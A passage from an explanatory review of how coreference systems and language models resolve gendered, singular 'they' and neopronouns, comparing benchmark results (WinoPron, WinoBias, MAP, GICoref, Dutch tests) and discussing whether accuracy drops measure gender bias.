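| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 25 |
| SpanBERT-large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 71 | 71 | 68 | 68 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 97.4 | 89.0 | 88 | 90 | 88 | 88 |

Object pronouns were hardest for every model. FLAN-T5-xl got 94% of the subject pronouns right and 89% of the possessives, but only 82% of the object pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is partly because "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training datasets.

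The new mix of forms explains much of the drop between the two test sets. Weighting FLAN-T5-xl's scores for the three forms by how often each appears in Winogender gives about 93, so the new mix accounts for roughly half of its fall from 97.4 to 89.0. The other changes account for the rest. LingMess's score fell mainly because of the "xe" sentences. Without them, it would have scored about 74 instead of 64.4.

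LingMess scored 4% on "xe", far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it left nearly all of these pronouns unlinked. The few links it made were all correct. Newer language models do much better. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), the best model got more than 95% right on most of the neopronouns tested, without being given any examples.

The scores for "they" and "xe" also help in interpreting the MAP results. In WinoPron, knowing a pronoun's gender never helps overall, because a stereotype that points to the right person in one sentence points to the wrong person in the paired sentence. LingMess's drop from 79% on "he" to 59% on "they" must therefore come from trouble with "they" itself, rather than from the loss of useful gender information. The same trouble could account for part of older systems' drop on MAP's neutral pronouns.

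### Bias or inability?

A system can get a sentence wrong because of the pronoun's gender or because it can't do the task. WinoPron's two consistency scores, one for twin pairs and one for all four pronouns, help distinguish these two causes.

| Model | Right on both twins | Right with all four pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| SpanBERT-base | 24.3% | 50.0% |
| LingMess | 33.3% | 4.2% |
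| CAW-coref | 34.7% | 18.3% |
| SpanBERT-large | 41.2% | 60.0% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 51.4% | 55.3% |

SpanBERT-base often gave the same answer whatever the pronoun, but it did no better than chance at telling the twin sentences apart. Like the 2016 neural system on Winogender, it was consistent partly because its answers depended little on how the sentence ended.

FLAN-T5-xl's 51.4% seems inconsistent with its accuracy. If it got 88.5% of the sentences right, wrong answers could affect at most 23% of the pairs. The likely explanation is that Gautam and colleagues used ten differently worded prompts with FLAN-T5 and counted a pair as a failure if the model got it wrong with any of them. In that case, the score partly measures sensitivity to the prompt, and we can't safely conclude that SpanBERT-large handles a change of pronoun better.

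Gautam and colleagues also propose a way to measure bias only where a system has shown that it can do the task:

1. Keep the twin pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people, right or wrong. This removes the pronouns it leaves unlinked.
2. Of these, keep the pairs it gets fully right with at least one pronoun.
3. Look for other pronouns with which it fails on the same pair, and note whom it chose.

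For example, a counselor informs a patient about "his" qualifications in one sentence and "his" insurance in the other. Suppose a system correctly links the first "his" to the counselor and the second to the patient, but picks the patient both times when "his" is changed to "her". It can evidently resolve the sentences, so the error counts as a negative bias between "her" and "counselor". If it had picked the counselor both times with "her", the bias would be positive.

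They applied this to the two SpanBERT models and found more negative biases than positive ones. A positive bias for some pronouns did not always come with a negative bias for others. For example, SpanBERT-large had a positive bias between "baker" and each of "her", "their" and "xyr", but no negative bias between "baker" and "his". Biases also differed between forms of the same pronoun. SpanBERT-base over-linked "them" to managers but under-linked "their". That difference is hard to explain as a social stereotype, and some of these biases may be noise.

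The second step is also a weak check on ability. A system that guessed between two answers with equal chance would get both sentences in a pair right a quarter of the time with each pronoun, so it would pass with at least one of the four pronouns about 68% of the time. Its failures with the other pronouns would then count as bias. SpanBERT doesn't guess at random, but SpanBERT-base shows more bias than SpanBERT-large on this measure and is also less accurate. Requiring success with two or three pronouns would be a stricter test.

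### Recent language models on WinoBias

The gap that Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 has shrunk but persists in small and mid-sized models. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available language models on WinoBias. They also added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions, using the same ones in both sentences of each pair.

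| Model | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | Gap | Gap with errors in 30% of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7% | 70.7% | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 94.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3% | 83.9% | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 12.2 |

Results from the three Qwen models suggest that the gap narrows as models get larger, and the strongest models of 2026 are much more capable than any of these.

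In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" is the housekeeper, because the carpenter is the one helping. The Mistral model answered correctly when the text was clean, but with errors added it chose the carpenter in eight out of ten attempts. In one of them, it gave the reason that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that models turn to the stereotype when the sentence is harder to understand. An edit that makes a passage awkward could have the same effect, so hiding one gender cue clumsily may make a system rely more on the remaining ones.

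Good scores on the original sets have also become harder to interpret. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that large models may have memorised Winogender, because so many researchers have used it. The result can depend on the surrounding text even when the template is new. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), adding context changed how likely every model was to choose "he" or "she".

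### Replacing the job with "someone" or "person"

A swap test changes the pronoun while keeping the occupation the same. Some newer experiments combine swapping with hiding: they make the noun gender-neutral, then compare "him" with "her". These experiments measure which pronoun a language model rates as more likely, not which of two people it links the pronoun to, so they provide only indirect evidence about coreference.

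Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, built a set of 837 distinct sentences that end in a pronoun, such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him". They compared how strongly a model favoured "him" over "her" before and after replacing the job with "someone". For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the male share across the set fell from 0.51 to 0.40, so the jobs had been pushing the model towards "him". In the chef sentence, the female share rose from 0.53 to 0.65, so the words "recipe" and "crafted" were enough to suggest a woman.

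The choice of neutral word made a large difference. With GPT-J, a model from 2021, the male share was 0.53 with the jobs, 0.41 with "someone" and 0.65 with "person". Jobs therefore seem to make this model more male-biased when compared with "someone", but less male-biased when compared with "person". On WinoBias, however, Sabir and Sharma found that the two words gave similar results.

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, simplified the type 2 sentences in WinoBias by replacing the job that the pronoun doesn't refer to with "person". For example, "The developer argued with the designer" became "The person argued with the designer", which leaves only one job to suggest a gender. They tested whether six models were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the average gap between confidence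 and accuracy, where zero is perfect.

A model was "right" if it chose the pronoun that three people and an expert had labelled as fitting the stereotype in that sentence. A model with no stereotypes would therefore score badly unless it was also unsure of its choices.

The gap ranged from 0.154 for Falcon3 7B to 0.429 for Gemma-2 9B. Gemma was biased even though it agreed with the labels only 51% of the time. Its error was 0.067 on sentences where people expected "him" and 0.895 where they expected "her", which suggests that it confidently favored "him" almost everywhere. The other five models also had higher errors on the "her" sentences (0.50 to 0.61) than on the "him" sentences (0.13 to 0.22).

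Sabir and colleagues didn't report results for the same sentences with both jobs left in, so the effect of the second job remains unknown. They did compare neutral nouns with jobs on the earlier set of sentences:

| Model | Job | "Someone" | "Person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.085 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.327 | 0.364 | 0.367 |

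They conclude that neutral nouns make calibration worse, which holds in every case except GPT-J with "person". But a worse score isn't necessarily a fault. If people chose their labels mainly because of the job, a model's predictions are less likely to match those labels when the job is hidden.

*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) provides more direct evidence on neutral nouns, including the kind of replacement that the MAP editors made. The researchers adapted a French experiment on human readers into pairs of English sentences. For instance, the first sentence mentions sportsmen, sportswomen or athletes, and the second mentions "some of the men", "some of the women" or "some of the people". They measured the probability a model assigned to each continuation, using 34 sets of nouns in 44 sentence frames.

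The largest model tested, Qwen2.5 32B, usually matched the gender of a gendered noun. After a neutral noun, "people" was the most likely continuation, but "men" was three times as likely as "women". In the singular, the most likely pronoun after a word like "athlete" was "he", followed by "she" and then "they", which was about an eighth as likely as "he".

So for this model, changing "sportswoman" to "athlete" removes a female cue and leaves a slight male one. If "sibling" works the same way, the MAP edits may have made some passages lean male instead of neutral. The evidence is indirect, since Bartl and colleagues mostly tested words for jobs and roles, and their sentences had no second person to choose between. The lean was also much weaker when the models continued 630 passages freely. They overwhelmingly followed a neutral noun with a neutral expression when they mentioned the same people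 again.

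## Loss of a gender cue or failure to read an unfamiliar pronoun

When accuracy falls on MAP's neutral-pronoun text, a system may have lost useful information about gender or failed to read the new pronoun. It may never have seen "xey" or "ze", and "they" usually refers to several people or things. Cao and Daumé report one score per system for "they", "xey" and "ze" combined, so readers can't tell these causes apart.

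Systems had little chance to learn neopronouns from their training text. Cao and Daumé searched the raw text of thirteen English coreference datasets for "hir", "xey" and "ey" and found none used as neopronouns. The only "hir" was almost certainly a typo for "his", and every "ey" was a shortened "they" in a speech transcript.

### Texts that already use other pronouns

Cao and Daumé also built a dataset, Gender Inclusive Coreference (GICoref), from unedited texts that already used these pronouns. It has 95 documents: Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. Forms of "he" make up 27% of the pronouns, "she" 20%, "they" 35% and neopronouns 18%. Some people change their name or pronouns partway through a text, and some are misgendered. In one story, a teacher insists on calling a student Felix and "he", although the student is Frisk and goes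 by "they".

Cao and Daumé each annotated every document and then resolved their disagreements. Their annotations had 92% agreement, and they found only about three ambiguous references. The texts are therefore clear enough for readers who know these pronouns.

They scored the systems with LEA (Link-based Entity-Aware), a metric Moosavi and Strube proposed in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?* (2016). Several older metrics give credit for finding an expression even if the system links it to the wrong thing. When Moosavi and Strube added 1,350 completely wrong groups to one system's output, its score on a standard metric rose from 60.5 to 62.2.

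LEA counts links instead. If a text mentions someone *n* times, those mentions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a link. Recall is the share of each person's links that the system found, averaged over everyone in the text and weighted by how often the text mentions them:

*recall = sum of (mentions × share of links found) / total mentions*

Precision applies the same calculation to the groups in the system's output, using the share of links in each group that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall.

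Suppose a text mentions a student five times, once by name and four times as "ze", and a reporter three times. The student's mentions form ten links and the reporter's form three. A system that misses two of the "ze"s but gets everything else right finds only three of the student's ten links. Its recall is (5 × 0.3 + 3 × 1) / 8, or 56%, although it found six of the eight mentions. Its precision is 100%, so its F1 is 72%.

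The table gives the GICoref results for the five systems that Cao and Daumé ran on MAP. The last three columns give the share of pronouns each system found, whether or not it linked them to the right person.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | "He" and "she" found | "They" found | Neopronouns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 40.4% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 68.8% | 22.3% | 33.6% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
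| Stanford deterministic | 50.8% | 23.9% | 32.5% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford statistical | 59.8% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
| Stanford neural | 59.4% | 24.0% | 34.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

The F1 scores are low compared with the roughly 60% that Stanford's neural system gets on a standard test set. The difference can't all be due to pronouns, because fan fiction and magazine articles differ from that test set in many other ways.

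On average, the systems found about 90% of the uses of "they" but only 13% of the neopronouns. F1 barely reflects this difference. Stanford's neural system found no neopronouns, yet its F1 was slightly higher than that of AI2's system, which found a quarter of them.

A system can detect a pronoun and still fail to link it to the right person. In one text, an artwork consisted of Sulkowicz, "who uses they/them pronouns", carrying a mattress around campus. Hugging Face's system detected "they" but linked it to the artwork. In another text, a student called Vasold wins something and "ze" talks to the school newspaper about it. Hugging Face's system detected "ze" but didn't link it to Vasold, and Stanford's deterministic system didn't detect the word.

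### How much of the MAP fall this could explain

A system can't choose the right antecedent for a pronoun it doesn't find. Suppose a system finds 96% of the pronouns in the original MAP passages and gets 70% of the passages right. An editor then replaces the pronouns with "they", "xey" and "ze" in equal shares. At the average GICoref rates, the system would find only about 39% of the new pronouns. Even if it resolved the pronouns it found as accurately as before, its accuracy would fall by 42 points, to 28%, without any loss of useful gender information. If the editor used only "they", accuracy would fall by about four points.

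The real figures for MAP may be quite different, since Cao and Daumé don't say how often they used each replacement. But the calculation shows that a large fall on the neutral-pronoun text doesn't establish that a system relies heavily on gender. The deterministic system's fall when names were hidden is better evidence, because that version of the text keeps "he" and "she".

Systems can also make mistakes with "they" after they have found it. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, ran a version of Hugging Face's system on Winogender, adding "xe" to the usual pronouns. The system got 43.8% of the sentences right with "he", 42.9% with "she", 27.9% with "they" and none with "xe". In most cases it did not put "xe" in any group. As on WinoPron, a pronoun's gender gives no useful information overall, so the drop of about 15 points with "they" must come from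 difficulty with the word itself.

Brandl and colleagues also measured BERT's perplexity on 384 pairs of sentences from an eye-tracking study. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In English, it was 1.49 times as high with "they" as with "he" or "she", and 2.37 times as high with "xe". In Swedish, it was 1.8 times as high with the gender-neutral pronoun "hen".

The original eye-tracking study found no evidence that Swedish readers had more difficulty with "hen" than with gendered pronouns. A new pronoun therefore needn't slow people down once it is established, but we can infer little from this about how American or British crowdworkers handle "xey", which is much less common in English than "hen" is in Swedish.

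### A Dutch test in which gender can't help

The best evidence that unfamiliar pronouns can cause a large fall by themselves comes from Dutch. In 2016, a transgender organisation in the Netherlands held a vote on gender-neutral pronouns, and "hen" won, ahead of "die". Both are now in use, but they are also old words with other meanings. "Hen" is a plural "them", and "die" usually means "that" or "who".

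van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024), in *Transforming Dutch*, tested a neural coreference system on a collection of Dutch documents that never used either word as a singular personal pronoun. They made four versions of the test documents, changing every third-person singular pronoun to "hij" (he), "zij" (she), "hen" or "die". In all four versions they also replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones where they could.

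Everyone in each version has the same pronoun, so a reader can't use it to tell people apart, even in the "hij" version. Any difference between the versions must come from how well the system reads the pronouns, not from losing a useful gender cue.

The researchers found LEA hard to interpret for this purpose, so they added a pronoun score, the percentage of pronouns that the system grouped with at least one correct antecedent. The score is lenient because the group can also contain mistakes.

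| Pronoun | LEA F1 | Pronoun score |
|---|---|---|
| hij | 51.3 | 88.4% |
| zij | 50.8 | 86.7% |
| hen | 49.1 | 75.9% |
| die | 48.4 | 57.5% |

With "die", the system got 31 percentage points fewer pronouns right than with "hij", but LEA fell by only three points because it also covers the other expressions in the documents. When Brandl and colleagues put neutral pronouns into Danish documents, F1 fell by a similarly small amount, from 0.64 to 0.62 at worst.

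They suggest that "die" did worse than "hen" because "hen" was already a personal pronoun, though a plural one. The system's training data contained "die" thousands of times, but not as a word for a particular person. A common word can therefore still be unfamiliar in the role an editor gives it.

### Why retraining on rewritten text worked

van Boven and colleagues tried two ways of improving the system. In one, they rewrote the training documents, using "hen" in half of them and "die" in the other half, and trained the system further on the result. In the other, they replaced each pronoun in the training documents with a tag for its grammatical role, such as subject or object. This second method, delexicalisation, is meant to teach a system that whatever appears in that position is a pronoun, however it is spelled.

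| Pronoun | Before | After training on "hen" and "die" | After training on tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| hij | 88.4% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| zij | 86.7% | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| hen | 75.9% | 90.2% | 72.9% |
| die | 57.5% | 89.6% | 57.2% |

Training on rewritten text almost closed the gap, while training on tags didn't help. The likely reason is that the system learned to handle the tags, which never appear in the test documents, but still had no examples of "die" referring to a person. Earlier results support this explanation. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022), which proposed delexicalisation, compares a system trained on ordinary text with one trained on tags, using English test documents with tags in place of pronouns. According to van Boven and colleagues, the system trained on tags did well, while the one trained on ordinary text did poorly.

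The extra training also helped the Dutch system mainly with the pronouns it covered, "hen" and "die". On six neopronouns the system had never seen, its score rose only from 46.7% to 53.4%. Its initial scores on these depended heavily on spelling. It got 84.6% with "zhij", which looks like a blend of "hij" and "zij", and 35.7% with "zem". But when the researchers trained it on each neopronoun separately, three rewritten documents raised the average from 49.7% to 67.3%, and fifteen raised it to 84.5%.

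The extra training added no gender cues to the rewritten documents, so the recovery shows that the system had enough other evidence to find most antecedents and was failing because the pronouns were unfamiliar. Some of the improvement probably had another cause, since "hij" also gained two points without appearing in the new training text. For example, the system may have adapted to the coded names.

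The same reasoning works less well for MAP, where "he" and "she" often do distinguish the two people. A system that recovers on MAP after training on neutral pronouns may have learned to read "xey", or to use sentence structure in place of gender. Recovery would show that the system can resolve pronouns without the gender cue, but not that it ignored the cue before that training.

### Newer language models

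Newer language models handle these pronouns much better than the systems from the MAP experiment. *Do They Understand Them?* covers five models from 2024 and 2025. Each test item first states someone's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then gives a sentence about that person with a blank to fill in. These are some of the accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

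| Model | he | they | ze | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 80.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 46.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude did at least about as well with neopronouns as with "he", but the two Qwen models did worse with neopronouns. DeepSeek-V3 did badly with every pronoun, including "he", so unfamiliar words can't be its main problem. Without the scores for "he", its low neopronoun scores would have looked like evidence of trouble with neopronouns. A few worked examples raised its score to 77.9% on "he" and 92.6% on "xe", so it may not have understood the task without them.

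This test measures whether a model can use a stated pronoun, not whether it can find an antecedent. The item lists all the forms the model needs, and it names only one person.

Models have more trouble when they have to continue a text without such a list. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* reports that most models tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", and that only some, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, made moderate use of "they" instead. This is misgendering but not necessarily a coreference error, because a model that changes "xe" to "he" may still link the pronoun to the right person.

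In Hartmann's more recent test, people and models labelled each "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic or singular. Kimi K3, which could search the web for the surrounding discussion, was the model that beat the human majority vote, scoring 94.5%. One person scored higher, with 95.7% on a subset of the comments.

Kimi K3 got every plural "they" right and did worst on singular "they", which MAP's edits create. Even on the singular uses, it did no worse than the average of the 20 human annotators Hartmann selected for their performance. A current model should therefore rarely fail on a MAP passage just because it takes "they" to mean a group.

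But a model can label the number correctly without knowing the antecedent. One commenter is disappointed to see "them" post on social media but not reply to "their personal email". The wording suggests one person, so a reader could choose "singular" without knowing that the person is an artist mentioned in an earlier comment. In the fully ablated Bobbitt passage, a model could recognise that "they" is singular without knowing whether it refers to Booth or Schneider. Hartmann also left out comments in which the meaning of "they" was truly ambiguous, and those may be the cases where a model most needs gender or some other cue.

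### Ways to separate the effects

The simplest improvement to the MAP experiment would be to report results separately for each replacement pronoun. Replacing "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze" hides the same gender information, so if a system loses 15 points with "they" and 50 with "ze", the extra 35 points come from the choice of pronoun. The 15-point loss is then a rough upper limit on the effect of losing the gender cue, since difficulty with "they" may account for part of it.

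Researchers could also score only the passages in which a system found the pronoun both before and after the edit. Using the same passages for both scores matters because a system may find "xey" mainly in easy sentences. This restriction would remove the largest problem with the older systems, but a system could still read "they" as plural and link it to both people. Researchers could measure how often this happens by counting "both" as a separate kind of answer, which Uppunda and colleagues allowed their systems to give.

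Another option is to test the new pronoun in a text with only one possible antecedent, so that losing a gender cue can't explain a failure. *I'm fully who I am* (2023) describes a small test of this kind, with sentences in which someone "is an american singer, songwriter" and then a pronoun "rose to prominence". Across 30 prompts, coreference tools from Hugging Face and AI2 detected forms of "he", "she" and "they", but no neopronouns.

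A researcher could use such a test to estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from failing to read the pronoun. Suppose a system links "she" correctly in all of 100 one-person passages but "ze" in only 90. In two-person passages, its accuracy is 80% with "she" and 60% with "ze". If it fails to read "ze" equally often in both kinds of passage, that failure alone would lower its accuracy from 80% to 72%. About eight of the 20 points would then come from the unfamiliar word and the other 12 from the lost gender cue.

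One-person passages are less useful for testing "they", because a plural "they" has no pair of people to refer to. GAP's passages would work better. In the one about Fujisawa and Motohashi, both curlers are women, so changing "she" to "they" removes nothing that helps to choose between them, but the pronoun could then mean both of them. A system that does worse after this edit is having trouble with "they". If its accuracy drops much further on MAP passages where the two people differ in gender, the extra drop is better evidence that it was using gender.

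Small drops in performance need to be compared with the effect of an unrelated edit, because systems can be sensitive to any change in the text. Brandl and colleagues also tested how well models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Switching to neutral pronouns made little difference to accuracy, and except for one Danish pronoun, the effect was about as large as that of replacing full stops with exclamation marks.

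## Does a fall in accuracy measure bias?

Cao and Daumé present their edits as a way of measuring gender bias. They use a definition from 1996 under which a biased system "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. A lower score doesn't establish any of that by itself. Getting from the score to the bias takes an argument with four parts:

1. The edits remove gender information and nothing else.
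2. The edited passage is a fair test, because someone could have written it that way.
3. Accuracy falls because the reader or system was relying on gender.
4. Relying on gender is a bias.

The edits clearly change more than gender, since a random surname hides who a person is and "xey" can be hard to read. They can also leave some gender information in place.

### Gender that survives the editing

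Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tested how much gender information remains in a text after the obvious cues are hidden. They used 8,992 recommendation letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology training programme. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and changed every male term on a long list to its female counterpart, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". Then they trained language models to predict the gender each applicant had reported.

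With only the names hidden, a small model called DistilBERT identified the person's gender correctly in 99.9% of the letters. After the other edits, it was correct in 63%. Since 69% of the letters were about men, a program that always answered "male" would have scored higher, although Alexander and colleagues describe the result as well above chance. The average of the scores for each gender is better evidence, because a program with no information would average 50% however often it answered "male". DistilBERT recognised 40% of the letters about women and 74% of those about men, an average of 57%. Some gender information survived the edits, but not much, since a seven-point difference is unlikely to be luck in a test set of about 900 letters.

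The applicants' gender still showed in how people wrote about them. Words such as "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed towards women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" towards men. When the researchers masked the most telling words and retrained DistilBERT, it did slightly worse but still better than chance. Llama 2's overall accuracy rose from 61% to 69% after the masking, but its average accuracy across the two genders fell to 50%. It had apparently stopped distinguishing men from women and started answering "male" almost every time.

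MAP passages probably contain similar wording, but readers may not use it. The models in the letters experiment learned from thousands of labelled examples, each a whole letter about one person. A coreference system gets a short passage about two people and hasn't been trained to infer gender from adjectives. Cao and Daumé also argue that the remaining gender cues have nothing to match once the pronoun is neutral. This limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Where readers do use those cues in the edited text, the fall in accuracy understates how much they rely on gender.

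Deleting more words wouldn't solve this. Masking "military" hides a hint about gender along with an applicant's service record. Alexander and colleagues warn that this kind of editing can hide people's achievements and experiences. In the passage about Lyndon Johnson's sister, "36th President" suggests a man, but it also helps the reader work out which sibling went into politics.

Their method suggests another edit for MAP, which is to give both people women's names and use "she" throughout. Gender would no longer separate the two people, and trouble with "xey" could no longer cause a fall in accuracy. Stereotypes could still bias the system towards one of them, and some passages would become false, since no woman was the 36th president.

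### What the writer would have written instead

An edited passage can be grammatical even if nobody would write it. A writer who used Martinez and Modi instead of John and Mary would probably have chosen something clearer than "her mother". Cao and Daumé therefore call the measured effect "a sort of upper bound" on the effect in text written without the cues.

Suppose hiding the cues makes a reader get 20 more passages wrong out of 100. If writers would have reworded 15 of those 20 to make them clear, the reader would get only five more wrong in real text.

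How much this matters depends on the research question. What the writer would otherwise have said makes little difference when measuring how much readers use gender in existing text, because the writer did leave "her" for the reader to work out, and the edit shows how often gender was needed. But results on the edited passages understate how well readers would cope with texts about people whose names and pronouns give no gender cues. The fall in accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on reliance on gender either, since gender cues left after the edit can make it too small.

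Unedited texts suggest that writers do adapt. Cao and Daumé found few ambiguous references in GICoref, which they take as a sign that people can resolve pronouns without relying heavily on gender. However, they were the only two annotators, so the result is better evidence of the documents' clarity than of how ordinary readers use gender.

GAP offers another check, because its writers used "he" and "she" even though gender couldn't distinguish the two people. If readers did better on GAP than on fully ablated MAP passages, the awkward wording of the edited text could be part of the reason. The passages in the two sets would have to be similar in length and difficulty for this comparison to be informative.

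### Other reasons for answers to change

A system's answers can also change because it is sensitive to context that shouldn't matter. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* tests this with WinoPron's sentences about jobs. The researchers replaced the pronoun in each sentence with a blank and asked five language models to fill it with a masculine or feminine pronoun. In "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", for example, the blank refers to the customer. The researchers then added a sentence before this one, in which the technician tells the customer that "she" has finished the repair. "She" refers to the technician, so the added sentence gives no information about the customer's gender.

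Before the researchers added an unrelated sentence containing a pronoun, four of the five models' choices correlated with how feminine people consider each role. Afterwards, only Llama 3.1 8B's choices still correlated significantly, and only when the added pronoun was masculine. For most models, the gender of the added pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else the researchers measured, including the stereotype. Unrelated sentences without a pronoun, such as "The sky is blue", generally had less effect.

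The researchers tested whether the models do more than repeat the last pronoun they saw, which would be the simplest explanation. They presented each pair of sentences in both orders and compared how often the two pronouns matched in gender. From the difference between the orders, they subtracted the changes in how often each pronoun was feminine. A model that always repeated the previous pronoun would produce a match every time in both orders, so nothing would remain. Any remainder means that the choice of pronoun depends on the context in a way that a general shift towards "he" or "she" can't explain. The researchers found this dependence, which they call irreducible, in 19% of the 180 pairs for Qwen2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4.

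These are small models by 2026 standards, and the researchers didn't give people the same task. The models also had trouble with coreference. When asked which of the two people the blank referred to, they were right only 45% to 74% of the time. If a model mistook the customer for the technician, repeating "she" would be reasonable, so some of the effect may come from confusing the two people.

Still, the result shows that a bias score from isolated sentences may not hold when those sentences appear among others. This is less of a problem for MAP because its passages come from real articles and already have some context. But the pronoun edit changes every pronoun in a passage, so a system could change its answer because of a pronoun that refers to someone else. Researchers could test this by editing only those other pronouns and leaving the marked one unchanged.

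The noun edit has a similar weakness. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models judge the plausibility of events inconsistently when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. For example, a model may rate a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as much less plausible. Changing "sister" to "sibling" also makes the noun more general, so accuracy may fall because the system lost a gender cue or because it is reacting to the vaguer noun. Making some ungendered nouns more general, such as changing "cottage" to "building", would show how large the second effect is.

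### When coreference tests disagree

Porada also shows that the better-scoring coreference system can change from one test to another. One comparison was between LinkAppend, a 13-billion-parameter language model, and LingMess, a dedicated coreference system, both trained on OntoNotes. LinkAppend scored higher on four of five other English datasets, but LingMess led 65.5 to 64.3 on the fifth, LitBank, a collection of literary texts. Porada suggests that LingMess marks fewer expressions, which usually lowers its score. LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of expressions, so marking fewer may help there.

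Some disagreements come from different definitions of coreference. In a sentence like "one of the guests is Professor Zhou", annotators of the PreCo dataset count "one of the guests" and "Professor Zhou" as coreferring, but OntoNotes annotators generally don't. Porada trained a version of LingMess on PreCo and ran it on OntoNotes, where it marked 1,158 of these structures, compared with 12 in the OntoNotes annotations. Nearly all of these links were errors by the OntoNotes definition, although the system had learned PreCo's definition correctly.

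MAP avoids most of these disputes because systems only have to decide which of two names a pronoun refers to. But as a measure of bias, it should meet a standard that Porada applies to coreference tests, convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing should give similar results. If the fall in accuracy on MAP measures reliance on gender, systems with larger falls should also rely more on gender in other tests. Cao and Daumé say their results echo earlier findings about job stereotypes, but they don't compare the five systems' rankings on MAP with their rankings on another test.

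### When using gender is reasonable

Even a perfect measure of reliance wouldn't settle whether the reliance is a bias. Cao and Daumé think a speaker who says "Tom and Mary went to his house" can rationally expect listeners to take "his" to mean Tom's, unless the context suggests otherwise. A system that ignored the names would misunderstand many speakers who had been clear. Cao and Daumé call names, gendered nouns and titles "risky", in contrast to safer cues such as sentence structure. They want developers to know the risks before using these cues, but don't ask developers to ban them.

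Reliance on gender can be called a bias because the errors it causes don't fall on people at random. A system that matches pronouns to names by default will tend to be wrong about people whose pronouns aren't the ones others expect from their names, many of whom are trans or non-binary. This is why Cao and Daumé also conclude that systems that rely heavily on gender can easily harm users.

Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible if the harm depends on how a system uses gender. A guess based on a name is much easier to defend when the text contains no better evidence than when the system ignores text that makes the right answer clear.

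A fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish a system that always follows gender cues from one that overrides them when the rest of the passage gives better evidence. Suppose one system of each kind answers 1,000 passages. The cues point to the right person in 980 passages and to the wrong one in 20, although the rest of the passage makes the right answer clear in those 20. With the cues hidden, both systems get 75% right in each group.

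| | Right answers where the cues help (of 980) | Right answers where the cues mislead (of 20) | Accuracy | Fall when the cues are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues hidden, either system | 735 | 15 | 75.0% | |
| Cues visible, system that always trusts them | 882 | 4 | 88.6% | 13.6 points |
| Cues visible, system that gives way | 882 | 15 | 89.7% | 14.7 points |

The system that ignores gender cues when other evidence contradicts them is better for everyone whose pronouns or name might mislead a reader, but its accuracy falls further when an editor hides those cues. A researcher who used the fall in accuracy as a bias score would wrongly rank this system as more biased than the other.

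The example also shows how an average hides which people a system fails. The first system fails 16 of the 20 people for whom the cues mislead, but those failures lower its overall accuracy by only 1.6 points. To find such failures, researchers need separate scores for people whose names don't suggest the pronouns they use. MAP's published results don't include such scores, and all its original marked pronouns are "he" or "she".

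Standard metrics have the same problem. Cao and Daumé point out that most coreference scores treat missing a "xyr" much like missing a "he", although the first error can add to an existing injustice. They also tested BLEU, a common machine translation score that compares a program's output with a human translation. They changed every form of "she" to "he" in the human translations from several test sets and scored the result against the originals. BLEU fell by only 0.67% on average, and by only about 3.1% in sentences that contained "he" or "she", so a translation program could misgender every woman in a text with little effect on its score.

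### When a system can't override its guess

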